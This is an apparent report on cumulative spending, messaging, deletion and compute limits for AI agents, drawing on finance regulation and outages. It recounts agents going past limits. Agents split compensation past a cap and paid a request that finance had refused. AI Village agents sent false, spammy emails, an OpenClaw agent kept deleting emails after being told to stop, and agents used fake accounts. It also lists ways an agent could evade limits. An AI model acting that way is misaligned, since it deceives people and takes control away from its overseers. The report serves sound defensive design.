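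Splitting an action can even be the careful choice. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes a test system that blocks a large payment until the buyer documents where the money came from. A compliance agent proposes paying part of it immediately and locking the rest in escrow until the buyer provides the evidence.

No published experiment seems to measure how often a single agent splits a refused action into permitted pieces without being prompted to. The closest test is in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a company that sells access controls for agents. A customer asked for a $1,200 refund when the agent could issue at most $500 per call. In 9 of 60 trials, the agent issued an unrequested partial refund within the limit. A full split would take at least three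 refunds, but in those trials the agent was already reducing the amount to fit the limit. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes a scenario about splitting a large transfer to avoid reporting rules. It treats the split as an attack on the agent, so it measures whether someone can induce an agent to split a transfer.

There is better evidence that small payments add up across several agents. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had five customer-service agents deal in turn with one simulated customer who kept asking for compensation. Each agent could pay the customer once, up to $20, without approval. An employee handbook capped compensation at $40 per customer per quarter and banned splitting payments to avoid the cap, but no software enforced the cap.

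The agents exceeded $40 in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those each payment was within the $20 limit. All ten models did this at least once, and five did it in every run. In one run, the customer had already received exactly $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the next agent read the new total of $50 and paid another $15.

Most of these agents probably didn't know about the cap and so weren't evading it. In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent that broke the cap could see what the customer had already received, but only six had searched the policy and only one mentioned the cap. The agents also had a reason to pay, since a large enough payment raised the customer's satisfaction score.

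Ma and colleagues then added a check at the point of payment that totalled what all the agents had paid the customer. In 20 new runs, no total exceeded $40, as expected, since code now blocked the excess. In some runs, however, finance rejected a request and a different agent then paid it on its own authority, which the check allowed because the total stayed under the cap. Preventing this requires checking every agent's payments against a record of refusals as well as a record of spending.

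### How financial rules deal with splitting

US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. To stop customers from avoiding the report by making several smaller deposits, the rules require banks to add transactions together. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the US bank regulators' joint council, explains how:

- The bank adds up a business day's cash across all its US branches.
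- It combines transactions that it knows are by or on behalf of the same person.
- It totals cash in and cash out separately, so a withdrawal doesn't cancel a deposit.
- Deposits at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday has therefore made one reportable deposit of $12,000.

A customer could still deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. A separate law on "structuring" covers this gap. U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to cause or try to cause a bank not to file a report, if done "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 in daily takings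 commits no offence, because the amounts have an innocent explanation.

An agent's purpose is a poor basis for controlling it. A court can spend months working out why someone made two deposits, but a payment system has to decide in under a second, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. The aggregation rule is easier to copy because it needs only a running total. The system can still flag suspicious patterns in its logs for a person to review, such as a refused payment followed by several smaller ones.

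European rules apply a similar idea to online payments. Customers normally have to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets payment companies skip this check for remote payments of up to €30, as long as the customer's previous remote payments since last authenticating either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority publishes a version with limits of £25, £85 and five payments.

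Read literally, these conditions count only *previous* payments, so they allow more than they appear to. A customer who has spent exactly €100 can make one more payment of €30, for a total of €130. Under the other condition, a customer who has made five payments of €30 can make a sixth, for a total of €180. As with model calls, enforcing a true maximum of €100 requires counting the new payment before allowing it.

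The two conditions also limit different things. The €100 condition would allow about 10,000 payments of one cent, while the five-payment condition would allow six. *ActWithin* (2026) analyses a related choice for an agent that may replace some payments in a batch with alternatives. If the agent may replace any one payment, a limit on the total amount replaced has to be high enough for the largest payment in the batch. In one example, a limit that high also allows three wrong replacements of 4 units each, while a limit of one replacement would allow only one of them. When all the payments are the same size, the two limits work equally well. An agent whose payments vary widely in size should have both.

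The European totals reset each time the customer authenticates, so these rules limit spending between identity checks, not total spending. The same design could work for agents if only a person can do the reset. An agent that can read the codes emailed to its user could presumably reset its own limit.

### What to add up, and for whom

A cumulative limit should count something that closely tracks the harm it is meant to prevent. An agent that may read 100 customer records per query can copy a 40,000-record database in 400 queries, so a privacy limit should count the distinct records the agent has read. An email limit should count recipients as well as messages. A spending limit should not restore an agent's allowance as soon as it requests a refund, because the agent could then spend $100, request a refund and spend another $100 before the shop has agreed to take anything back.

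Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether to total actions by run, agent, person or organisation. The unit chosen is sometimes called the aggregation key.

| The total covers | How spending can escape it |
|---|---|
| One run | Someone or something starts another run |
| One agent | A second agent continues the work |
| One user | The user has two accounts |
| One organisation | Employees use personal accounts |
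| One recipient, such as a customer | The recipient uses several names |

In the customer-service experiment, the limit had to cover the total paid to each recipient. A limit on each agent's total would have been useless, because no agent paid the customer more than once. Uber's original limit applied to each coding tool separately, which left a different gap. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) can apply a user's limit to a whole group of models, so the user doesn't get a new allowance by switching to another model in the group.

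Regulators have had to settle similar questions. The European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* records a bank's question about whether the low-value payment limits apply to an account as a whole or to each person authorised to use it, and whether all of a person's cards count together. In the US, many workers may cash pay cheques from the same employer on the same day, and a total for each employer's account would have produced a report every payday. Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions* cites a 1992 letter in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, told banks not to add these cheques together because each worker is collecting their own money.

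### Over what period

A limit of $100 per calendar day resets at midnight, like the gateway budgets, so an agent can spend $200 in a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling window prevents this by adding up the previous 24 hours of spending each time the agent tries to spend more. A token bucket can also prevent this if it holds dollars instead of permits. The table compares the most an agent can spend under each type of limit.

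| Limit | In a few minutes | In any 24 hours | In any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per calendar day | $200 | $200 | $3,100 |
| $100 per rolling 24 hours | $100 | $100 | $3,000 |
| Bucket of $100, refilling at $100 a day | $100 | $200 | $3,100 |
| Bucket of $50, refilling at $50 a day | $50 | $100 | $1,550 |

A rolling window needs a record of the time and amount of every payment in the past 24 hours, while a bucket needs only its balance and the time of the last update. The bucket also refills gradually, so an agent that spends $100 at noon has $50 available by midnight with the larger bucket, but has to wait until noon the next day under the rolling limit. The smaller bucket matches the rolling limit's 24-hour maximum but never allows a single $60 purchase. For an agent that buys a few things a day, the rolling window seems the better choice, because the record is short and the limit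 works as most people would expect. A bucket makes more sense for thousands of small API calls.

None of these prevents small, steady losses from adding up. An agent that wastes $100 every day stays within the rolling daily limit and loses $3,000 in a month. Adding a monthly limit, which gateways allow, would cap the loss.

If a calendar limit is unavoidable, it should reset when the agent is idle or someone is watching. According to CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, US casinos add up cash over a "gaming day", which presumably suits them because they are busy at midnight.

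A cumulative limit can also apply to a task instead of a time period. *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) requires ordinary US businesses to report more than $10,000 in cash from one transaction or from several "related transactions". An agent could similarly have a limit for each invoice or project. There would be no reset to exploit, but someone other than the agent should decide which payments are related.

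The timing of the check matters too. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application that needs a manager's review if past losses exceed $250,000. The system checks after finding $210,000 in losses and lets the application through. A later document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't check again. An agent could cause the same problem by getting approval for a $900 order and then adding $300 of extras. Checking the final total just before payment would catch both.

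### Dividing a budget among subagents

Suppose a parent agent has $20 and starts five subagents. If each subagent gets its own $20, the six agents can spend $120 in total. If every subagent then starts five more on the same terms, the total rises to $620 across 31 agents.

The solution is to take each subagent's budget out of the parent's. With $3 for each of the five, the parent has $5 left for itself and the total is still $20. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this works at any depth. Let B be an agent's budget, c its own spending and B₁ to Bₖ the budgets of its subagents. The rule for every agent is

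c + B₁ + … + Bₖ ≤ B.

An agent with no subagents spends at most B. If an agent's subagents each keep their own branch of the tree within budget, the agent's whole branch can spend at most c + B₁ + … + Bₖ, which is at most B. Repeating this argument up the tree shows that all the agents together stay within the original budget. Before the first model call, software can also check that the planned budgets add up.

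*Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests dividing a budget among subagents in proportion to the estimated difficulty of their subtasks, or equally if the difficulty is unknown. It recommends holding back 10–15% for coordination and surprises. With a 10% reserve, a $20 budget split equally among five subagents gives each $3.60. If one finishes after spending $1.60, its unused $2 goes back into the reserve for the others.

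The rule should cover more than money. For example, five subagents that may each delete three files can delete 15 in total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits on irreversible effects and on the number of levels of delegation, and these limits can only shrink with each delegation. Delegation can also let agents bypass human approval. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, a parent agent can't approve a subagent's request, and the request always goes to the person in charge.

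Implementing the rule is harder than stating it:

- **Negative budgets.** An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, accepted negative amounts. A parent with $20 that gave a subagent −$5 would have ended up with $25.
- **Simultaneous requests.** Subagents running in parallel can claim the same money unless the subtraction is atomic. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, lists 11 incidents with this kind of fault. When Khan reproduced it, the faulty version overspent in all 30 trials, while a version with a properly locked counter never did.
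- **Early refunds.** Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a budget for two payments can produce three. Subagents A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes that A has failed and gives its allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through.

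To prevent the third payment, the system should keep A's allowance reserved unless the payment service confirms that A's payment did not and will not happen. This is how it should treat the reservation for a model call whose response got lost.

### New sessions, accounts and services

A cumulative limit works only if one counter records every relevant action. Starting a new session can reset a session limit, and an agent with two cards, each limited to $100 a day, can spend $200 a day. If a customer deposits $9,000 in cash at each of two banks, neither bank can total the deposits because each sees only its own.

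The simplest solution is to send everything through one counter, such as a gateway or a single wallet. If that isn't possible, the owner can divide the total in advance, for example by putting $60 a day on one card and $40 on the other, but then money on one card can't cover a purchase on the other. Zhu and Wang prove that some such division is unavoidable when two parts of a system lose contact. If $20 remains in a shared budget and each part can spend it without checking with the other, they could spend $40 in total. Each part needs its own share beforehand, or it has to stop spending until the connection returns.

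Even a single central counter can keep the wrong total because, as Kurady and colleagues point out, aliases and multiple accounts can make one person look like several. They add that better logs don't help if the system can't tell which entries belong together. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to open accounts or create API keys, and each account or key it uses should have a named owner, with its usage counted toward that owner's total.

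### When totals block legitimate work

Broader totals also stop more legitimate work. Suppose a company has 30 offices, and an agent at each orders $90 of supplies on the same morning. A company-wide limit of $1,000 a day would block every order after the eleventh, although all of them are normal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that spending policies that are too strict obstruct agents' legitimate work, while those that are too loose allow large unauthorised transactions.

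Tiered limits avoid some of this conflict by sending larger amounts to a person for approval instead of refusing them. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a purchasing agent may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. *Provable Authority* (2026) uses the same figures and adds more tiers. The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice from a regular supplier by itself. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval from a manager and, because it exceeds $25,000, from a second person. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't raise the agent's usual limits, so one exception doesn't make the next large payment easier.

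The agent could still make five payments of $5,000 in a month without anyone's approval, so the monthly limit should be an amount the company can afford to lose. The approval tiers also need to use the total the company has agreed to pay each supplier during the month. If only single payments above $25,000 need a second approver, two payments of $25,000 would avoid that requirement.

Approvals take people's time, but an agent doesn't need one for every purchase. A person who had to approve each of 40 purchases at $50 would probably stop reading the requests. If the agent may spend $500 before asking for another $500, the same $2,000 job needs only three further approvals.

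A warning before the limit can also reduce disruption. In an example from *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, users get an email at 90% of their monthly allowance and are blocked at 100%. The block appears to lift automatically after a set number of hours and to apply only once a month, so it slows spending without capping it. That may be enough for an employee who has read the email, but an unattended agent could resume spending once the block lifts.

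## Limits on messages, deletions and other outward actions

A spending cap does little to limit how many emails an agent sends. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading a 2,000-token prompt and writing a 300-token email costs about 3 cents, so a $5 cap allows almost 180 emails. Posting a comment costs about the same as sending an email. If the agent writes a script that sends one email to thousands of addresses, the only charge is for writing the script.

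In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent with $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet, a metered model budget and 24 hours to turn the $4.75 into $10. It also had rules against borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents and claiming to be human. None of these limited how many strangers it could contact.

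### The AI Village emails

The AI Village project gives agents their own computers, Google accounts and open-ended goals. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Most of the emails also contained false statements. The charity Heifer International turned down a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built, and the agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated it. When promoting a puzzle game, most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first and began making things up after about five to ten. A person reviewing each agent's emails after the first five might have caught this early.

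In December the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could in a week. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an AI-written summary, mentions 157 "acts" by Christmas Day. The programmer Dan Abramov complained that spam is not kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, replied "Stop." Rob Pike, a co-creator of Go, was furious.

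Claude Opus 4.5 emailed three well-known programmers at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43, according to the log Willison (2025) recovered in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. A rate limit would not have done much to stop these emails, because one email about every 15 minutes is slower than many people work. Google's quota would not have stopped them either. Even if one agent had sent 157 emails in a single day, it would have used less than 8% of a paid account's daily limit.

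In response, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. A day after the complaints, they also banned pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The agents complied, but these rules were only instructions in a prompt. Willison first thought disabling the email accounts would be better, then realised that an agent with a web browser could register another. That's a good reason to keep the instruction, but blocking the accounts would still have been worthwhile, because the email to Pike went through the account the organisers had supplied.

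### Counting something close to the harm

The organisers' rule effectively caps the number of strangers an agent can contact at zero. A stranger is anyone outside the organisation who has never written to the agent. Counting strangers is better than counting emails, because Gmail allows up to 500 outside recipients on one message. An agent limited to 20 emails a day could reach 2,000 strangers with four of them.

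The table gives similar choices for other actions.

| Action | Easy thing to count | Closer to the harm | What the better count still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending email | Messages | Distinct strangers contacted | Repeated messages to one stranger |
| Proposing code changes | Requests opened per day | Requests waiting for review | Time spent on requests the agent has since withdrawn |
| Deleting records | Records deleted | Share of the collection deleted | Which records they were |
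| Shutting down servers | Servers removed | Capacity remaining | Which servers they were |
| Trading | Orders placed | Total exposure, including unfilled orders | Whether the trade was a good idea |

A percentage limit on deletions works better than a fixed number because collections vary in size. Deleting 100 records would be routine in a database of ten million but a disaster in a list of 120 clients. The percentage needs a fixed base, though. If an agent may delete 1% of the current records on each run, 100 runs can leave only 37% of them. Limiting total deletions for the month to 1% of the records held at its start prevents this.

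Some email services let an operator enforce limits like these outside the agent. Nylas' *Agent email policies* describes a daily cap on emails from an agent's account and recommends setting it before anything else, in case of a runaway loop. Without it, the maximum for the operator's plan applies. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes a list of approved recipients, with emails to anyone else rejected before they are sent. Such a list is too strict for an agent whose job is to find new customers, but a cap of, say, ten strangers a day would suit it.

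### What platform quotas allow

Most platforms already limit how much one account can do. These figures come from the companies' documentation, and the last column is for an agent that works at the maximum all day.

| Service | Quota | Stated purpose | Most an agent could do in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (paid Workspace account) | 2,000 messages and 2,000 different outside recipients in 24 hours | Healthy systems and safe accounts | Email 2,000 strangers |
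| GitHub | Generally 80 new pieces of content a minute and 500 an hour | Preventing abuse and keeping the service available | Post 12,000 comments or other items |
| Slack (workplace chat) | About one message a second per channel, plus an unpublished limit for the workspace | A predictable, pleasant experience | Post up to 86,400 messages in one channel |
| WhatsApp for businesses | 250, 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 or unlimited people in 24 hours, not counting replies to recent customer messages | None given | Message 250 people from a new account, or any number at the top level |

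WhatsApp's quota uses the best unit of the four because it counts people instead of messages, but an agent that sends far more than its operator intended could raise its own limit, as long as recipients don't object. Once a business has passed Meta's checks and reached the 2,000 level, its limit rises automatically if its messages are of high quality and it has used at least half of its current limit in the past week. According to Meta's *Messaging Limits*, each increase takes effect within six hours.

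The operator can't simply switch these quotas off, so they are a useful backstop against the worst malfunctions. An agent stuck in a loop that sends one email a second would hit Gmail's limit after about 33 minutes. But the quotas protect the platforms, and a volume of email that is harmless to Google's servers can ruin a small company's reputation. *Rate limits* explains that Slack tries to quiet apps that behave like spammers, yet one message a second would make any channel unusable long before the day ended.

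In 2025, Slack limited new, unvetted commercial apps to reading 15 messages per request to prevent them from copying data in bulk, according to its *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025). The limit doesn't cover apps that a company builds for itself. The company is responsible for guarding against its own agent, which could leak messages just as well.

Quotas also depend on the type of account. Gmail trial accounts can reach 500 outside recipients a day, a quarter of the paid allowance. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* lists a limit of 5,000 requests an hour for most users and 15,000 for some apps owned by organisations on its enterprise plan. An agent at a large company may therefore have a higher quota than a hobbyist's, even though it can probably do more damage. Google and GitHub can both change some of their limits without notice.

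No platform counts what an agent does on other platforms. An agent that can email 2,000 strangers a day through Gmail and message another 2,000 through WhatsApp can contact 4,000 in total, and ten agents with a Gmail account each, as in AI Village, can email 20,000. WhatsApp closed one such gap in October 2025 by making all of a business's phone numbers share one limit instead of each having its own, according to Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*. Quotas per account also do little to stop an agent that opens more accounts. ISPR's *AI agents create fake identities and deceive humans* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents used fake accounts.

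Hitting a quota can also disrupt other people's work. Gmail may stop an account from sending for up to 24 hours, so an agent that shares its owner's account can stop the owner from sending email too. On GitHub, an app with the higher allowance can use up the smaller allowance that a developer's other tools rely on. Suspensions can be broader still. In 2026 GitHub suspended the whole AI Village organisation's account, which blocked every agent's uploads. AI Digest reports that the agents prepared 17 bundles of changes while they waited.

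An operator should therefore set its own caps well below the platforms' quotas, and give the agent a separate account.

### Limits on AI contributions to open source

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers, but their maintainers, often volunteers, have to review each change. An agent can write a pull request (a proposed change) in minutes, but a person still needs about as long as before to review one. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers accepted about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026. These figures include pull requests written by people and leave out rejected ones, so they don't show what share of all submitted pull requests comes from agents.

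Some projects have responded with bans. In January 2026 the network software project FreeRADIUS announced that it would ban anyone who submitted clearly untested AI code. DeKok (2026) wrote in *Policy on AI Agents* that there wasn't enough time in the day to review it. The policy still allows AI for tasks such as summaries. This seems typical, since most of the project policies that Hora (2026) studied in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* are positive about AI but emphasise disclosure and human involvement.

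GitHub gave maintainers several new controls in 2026:

- In February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced settings to turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators.
- In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) introduced a cap on how many requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust.
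- Later that month, maintainers gained a setting that lets only collaborators open issues (bug reports and suggestions), according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).
- In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) let organisations manage the cap centrally for all their projects.

The cap on open requests is well designed because it tracks the maintainers' unfinished work. With a cap of three, an agent can never have more than three requests waiting, whereas a limit of three a day would let it add 90 to the queue in a month. Requests from an AI agent count toward the limit of the person using it, so adding agents doesn't raise the limit.

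GitHub's cap on open requests in each project has gaps. Contributors can close their own requests, so an agent could keep withdrawing old ones and opening new ones. Draft requests don't count toward the cap. GitHub also acknowledges that a per-project cap doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects. With a limit of two per project, an agent could open 600 requests across 300 projects, and GitHub's general limit on new content would allow that in under two hours. GitHub is exploring controls that work across projects.

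Maintainers of Homebrew, OpenClaw and AutoGPT have praised the limits, and AutoGPT's Nicholas Tindle says they make the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose these quotes for its own announcement and gives no figures on how much review time the limits have saved.

### Knight Capital and limits on trades

Automated trading systems could do harm quickly and easily long before AI agents could. On August 1, 2012, a software fault caused the US brokerage Knight Capital to buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what went wrong.

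Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped sending child orders once that order was filled. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer had a working limit.

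In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On August 1 the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders long after the customer orders were filled. It made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would not have helped.

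Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected this limit to the system that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion more than it had sold in some stocks, and sold $3.15 billion more than it had bought in others. These positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have triggered within a second. Knight lost about 7% of the total, which suggests it would have lost about $140,000 if trading had stopped at the limit.

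Such a low limit might have caused false alarms, since the account also held other positions. But even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have triggered in about 40 seconds, at a cost of about $7 million.

Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the position growing, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, and nobody acted on them. The engineers then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

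Almost two years before the accident, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) set out the US market access rule, which required better controls than Knight had. Brokers must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer's total, or the firm's own, above a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the review never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first under the rule.

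Several details of the case apply to agents that trade or make payments:

- **Exposure shouldn't cancel out across different assets.** If Knight had subtracted its net sales from its net purchases, its exposure would have appeared to be $350 million, less than it went on to lose. Purchases and sales of the same stock can reasonably cancel out, but the totals for different stocks should be added together.
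- **Pending actions count.** The SEC criticised Knight because its trading groups' limits ignored orders that had gone out but not yet been filled. Reserving money before each model call solves the same problem.
- **The task can supply the cap.** The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In the same way, if someone asks an agent to refund 12 customers, the refund tool can refuse a thirteenth refund.
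- **Temporary increases should expire.** FINRA's *Market Access*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms have no procedure to make sure that limits raised during the day return to their old values.

### The S3 outage and limits on deletions

On February 28, 2017, an Amazon employee was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. The employee was authorised to do the work and followed an established procedure, but mistyped part of a command meant to remove a few servers. The command removed many more, including servers that S3 needed to find its customers' files and store new ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* says the mistake happened at 9:37 am and S3 didn't work normally again until 1:54 pm. Other Amazon services in the region also failed.

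A permission check wouldn't have helped, because the employee had permission. Amazon changed the tool so that it removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a part of the system below its minimum required capacity.

Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs at least 800. If someone means to remove 5 but types 500, a tool that enforces only the minimum removes 200 at once and then stops, leaving the service running with no spare capacity. If the tool also limits removals to ten servers a minute, it takes 20 minutes to reach the minimum, and someone may notice the mistake after the first 30 or 40 are gone.

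The same design suits an agent that deletes files or emails. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *How to control AI agents before they control you*, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta employee's emails in bulk despite orders to wait for approval, and kept going when she messaged it to stop. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have given her more time to reach the computer. But at that rate an unattended agent can empty an inbox of 5,000 emails in 8 hours and 20 minutes, so the inbox also needs a minimum number of emails below which the agent can't delete any more.

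## Quotas on computing and cloud resources

An agent that runs code can overload the machine it works on, but the operating system can prevent this. An agent with a cloud account can also rent more machines, and the first machine's limits don't apply to those.

### Limits inside one machine

Linux enforces limits through control groups, which are sets of processes (running programs) that share the same limits. Anything a process starts joins its group, so an agent can't normally escape a limit by moving its work to a second program. *Control Group v2*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the settings, which impose no limit until someone changes them. Limiting disk space, ordinary network traffic or elapsed time requires other tools.

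| Resource | What sets the limit | What happens at the limit | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | cpu.max | Processes wait for the next period | Slow commands |
| Memory, soft limit | memory.high | Linux slows the group and reclaims memory | Slow commands |
| Memory, hard limit | memory.max | Linux kills a process if it can't free memory | A command that dies, often without a reason |
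| Number of processes | pids.max | Linux refuses to start another | An error such as "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Disk speed | io.max | Reads and writes wait | Slow commands |
| Disk space | A file system quota | Writes fail | An error about space |
| Network traffic | A firewall or traffic shaper | Data waits or gets dropped | Slow downloads or failed connections |
| Elapsed time | An outside timer, then cgroup.kill | Everything in the group dies | Nothing, if the agent is in the group |

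The processor limit works much like a token bucket. By default it applies to each tenth of a second, so allowing 0.2 seconds of processor time per period lets the group keep two processors busy. A forgotten process could still use 336 processor-hours in a week, which is why the timer matters. The kill command also ends processes that start while it is running, so a program can't escape it by repeatedly copying itself. Linux can instead freeze a group, which preserves the work for inspection, but a rented machine costs the same while its processes are frozen.

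Control groups may not cover work that another program starts for the agent. If the agent adds a job to the machine's scheduler, or starts a new container through its container service, the new process may belong to a different group.

Memory is hard to cap well because agents use it in short bursts. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded coding agents on 144 software tasks. The agent program itself used a steady amount of about 185 MB, but running tests or installing software could push the total far higher for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, while another task never needed more than 197 MB.

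A memory cap near an agent's average use would kill ordinary test runs. Zheng and colleagues argue that a cap at the peak wastes over 90% of the memory, but that is true only if the operator reserves the memory for each agent, which a Linux limit does not do. An operator could cap each of 64 agents at 4 GB on a 128 GB machine and rely on their bursts coming at different times. If too many bursts coincided, the machine would run short of memory, and Linux might kill a process belonging to an agent that had done nothing unusual.

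Memory can also build up over a run. With each of the two models tested, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row in at least 85% of tasks, and in one case 56 times. Repeated attempts left up to 502 MB unreleased, so a memory cap that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for a later one. Because this repetition is common, a repeated-failure detector that counted identical commands without checking whether the results were changing would stop a lot of normal work.

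If Linux kills a test, the agent loses one command, but if it kills the agent program, the run can lose everything the program held in memory. Starting again may mean repeating the setup of the container and the agent, which took 31–48% of total task time in the study, and the second attempt may follow a completely different path.

Zheng and colleagues therefore put each command in its own small group inside the agent's group. Their system slows a command down before resorting to killing it. If the command dies anyway, the agent gets a message with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. They replayed three recorded runs on a machine with slightly too little memory. Linux killed one of the three when their system was off, but all three finished when it was on. The test used no live agents, so it's unclear how well agents would respond to the message.

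### Quotas on a cluster

Many companies use software called Kubernetes to run containers across a cluster of machines. An administrator can divide the cluster into namespaces, for example one for each agent, and give each namespace a quota. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* lists the resources a quota can limit, including processors, memory, storage and GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models). A quota can also limit the number of scheduled jobs, which would stop an agent from creating hundreds of them.

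Kubernetes refuses a request that would exceed a quota and returns an error naming the limit. In an example from OKD, a platform built on Kubernetes, a namespace with a quota of one GPU can't start a second GPU job even though the machine has another GPU free. The error also gives the amounts requested and in use, so an agent that reads it can tell what went wrong.

Agents don't always get this error. They often ask Kubernetes for a "Deployment", an instruction to keep a certain number of copies of a program running. Kubernetes accepts the Deployment even if the quota then blocks the copies. An agent that checks only whether its request succeeded could report that a service is running when nothing has started.

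Lowering a quota doesn't stop anything already running. If an agent is using four GPUs and the administrator cuts its quota to zero, it keeps all four until its jobs end or someone stops them. A quota on temporary disk space applies only to containers that declare how much they need. Quotas can restrict an agent only if it has no permission to edit its quota or create a new namespace without one.

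Kubernetes can apply a separate quota to containers that have no deadline. Setting that quota to zero would force every new container to have a deadline. But any deadline satisfies the rule, even one ten years away, so the administrator needs another rule to limit how long the deadline can be.

### Restrictions on a cloud account

Cloud providers set their own quotas on how many processors or GPUs an account can rent. These quotas can be far higher than an agent needs. The agent behind the reported $6,531 AWS bill rented five 48-processor machines, so its account must have allowed at least 240 processors.

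Provider quotas often apply to each region separately. Suppose an account may run four machines, at $30 an hour each, in each of 15 regions. Its total limit is 60 machines and $1,800 an hour. A sample policy in AWS's *General examples* (2025) blocks most activity outside two approved regions, which would lower the total to eight machines and $240 an hour.

Companies can also restrict the type of machine. An answer on AWS's community forum, in *restrict ec2 instance type*, gives a policy that allows only two very small types in one region, which would have blocked the 48-processor machines. The policy applies only when a machine is launched, so resizing an existing one needs its own rule. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* similarly warns that a policy restricting new disks to one type doesn't prevent someone from changing the type later.

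These restrictions are strongest when the organisation sets them, rather than the individual account. Towards the Cloud explains that AWS lets an organisation set policies that override permissions inside its accounts, so even an account's administrator can't get around them. A company can therefore give its agents a separate account with broad permissions and still prevent them from renting large machines. The sample region policy exempts two administrator roles, so it only works if the agents can't use those roles. A separate account also makes leftover resources easier to find, because everything in it belongs to an agent.

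### Why a quota on machines doesn't cap the total

A quota on running machines limits how fast an agent can spend, but not the total. With a quota of four machines at $30 an hour each, the agent can spend $120 an hour. If it starts all four and everyone forgets about them for a week, the bill is $20,160, even though the agent stayed within its quota. Billing delays can also hide the first day's cost.

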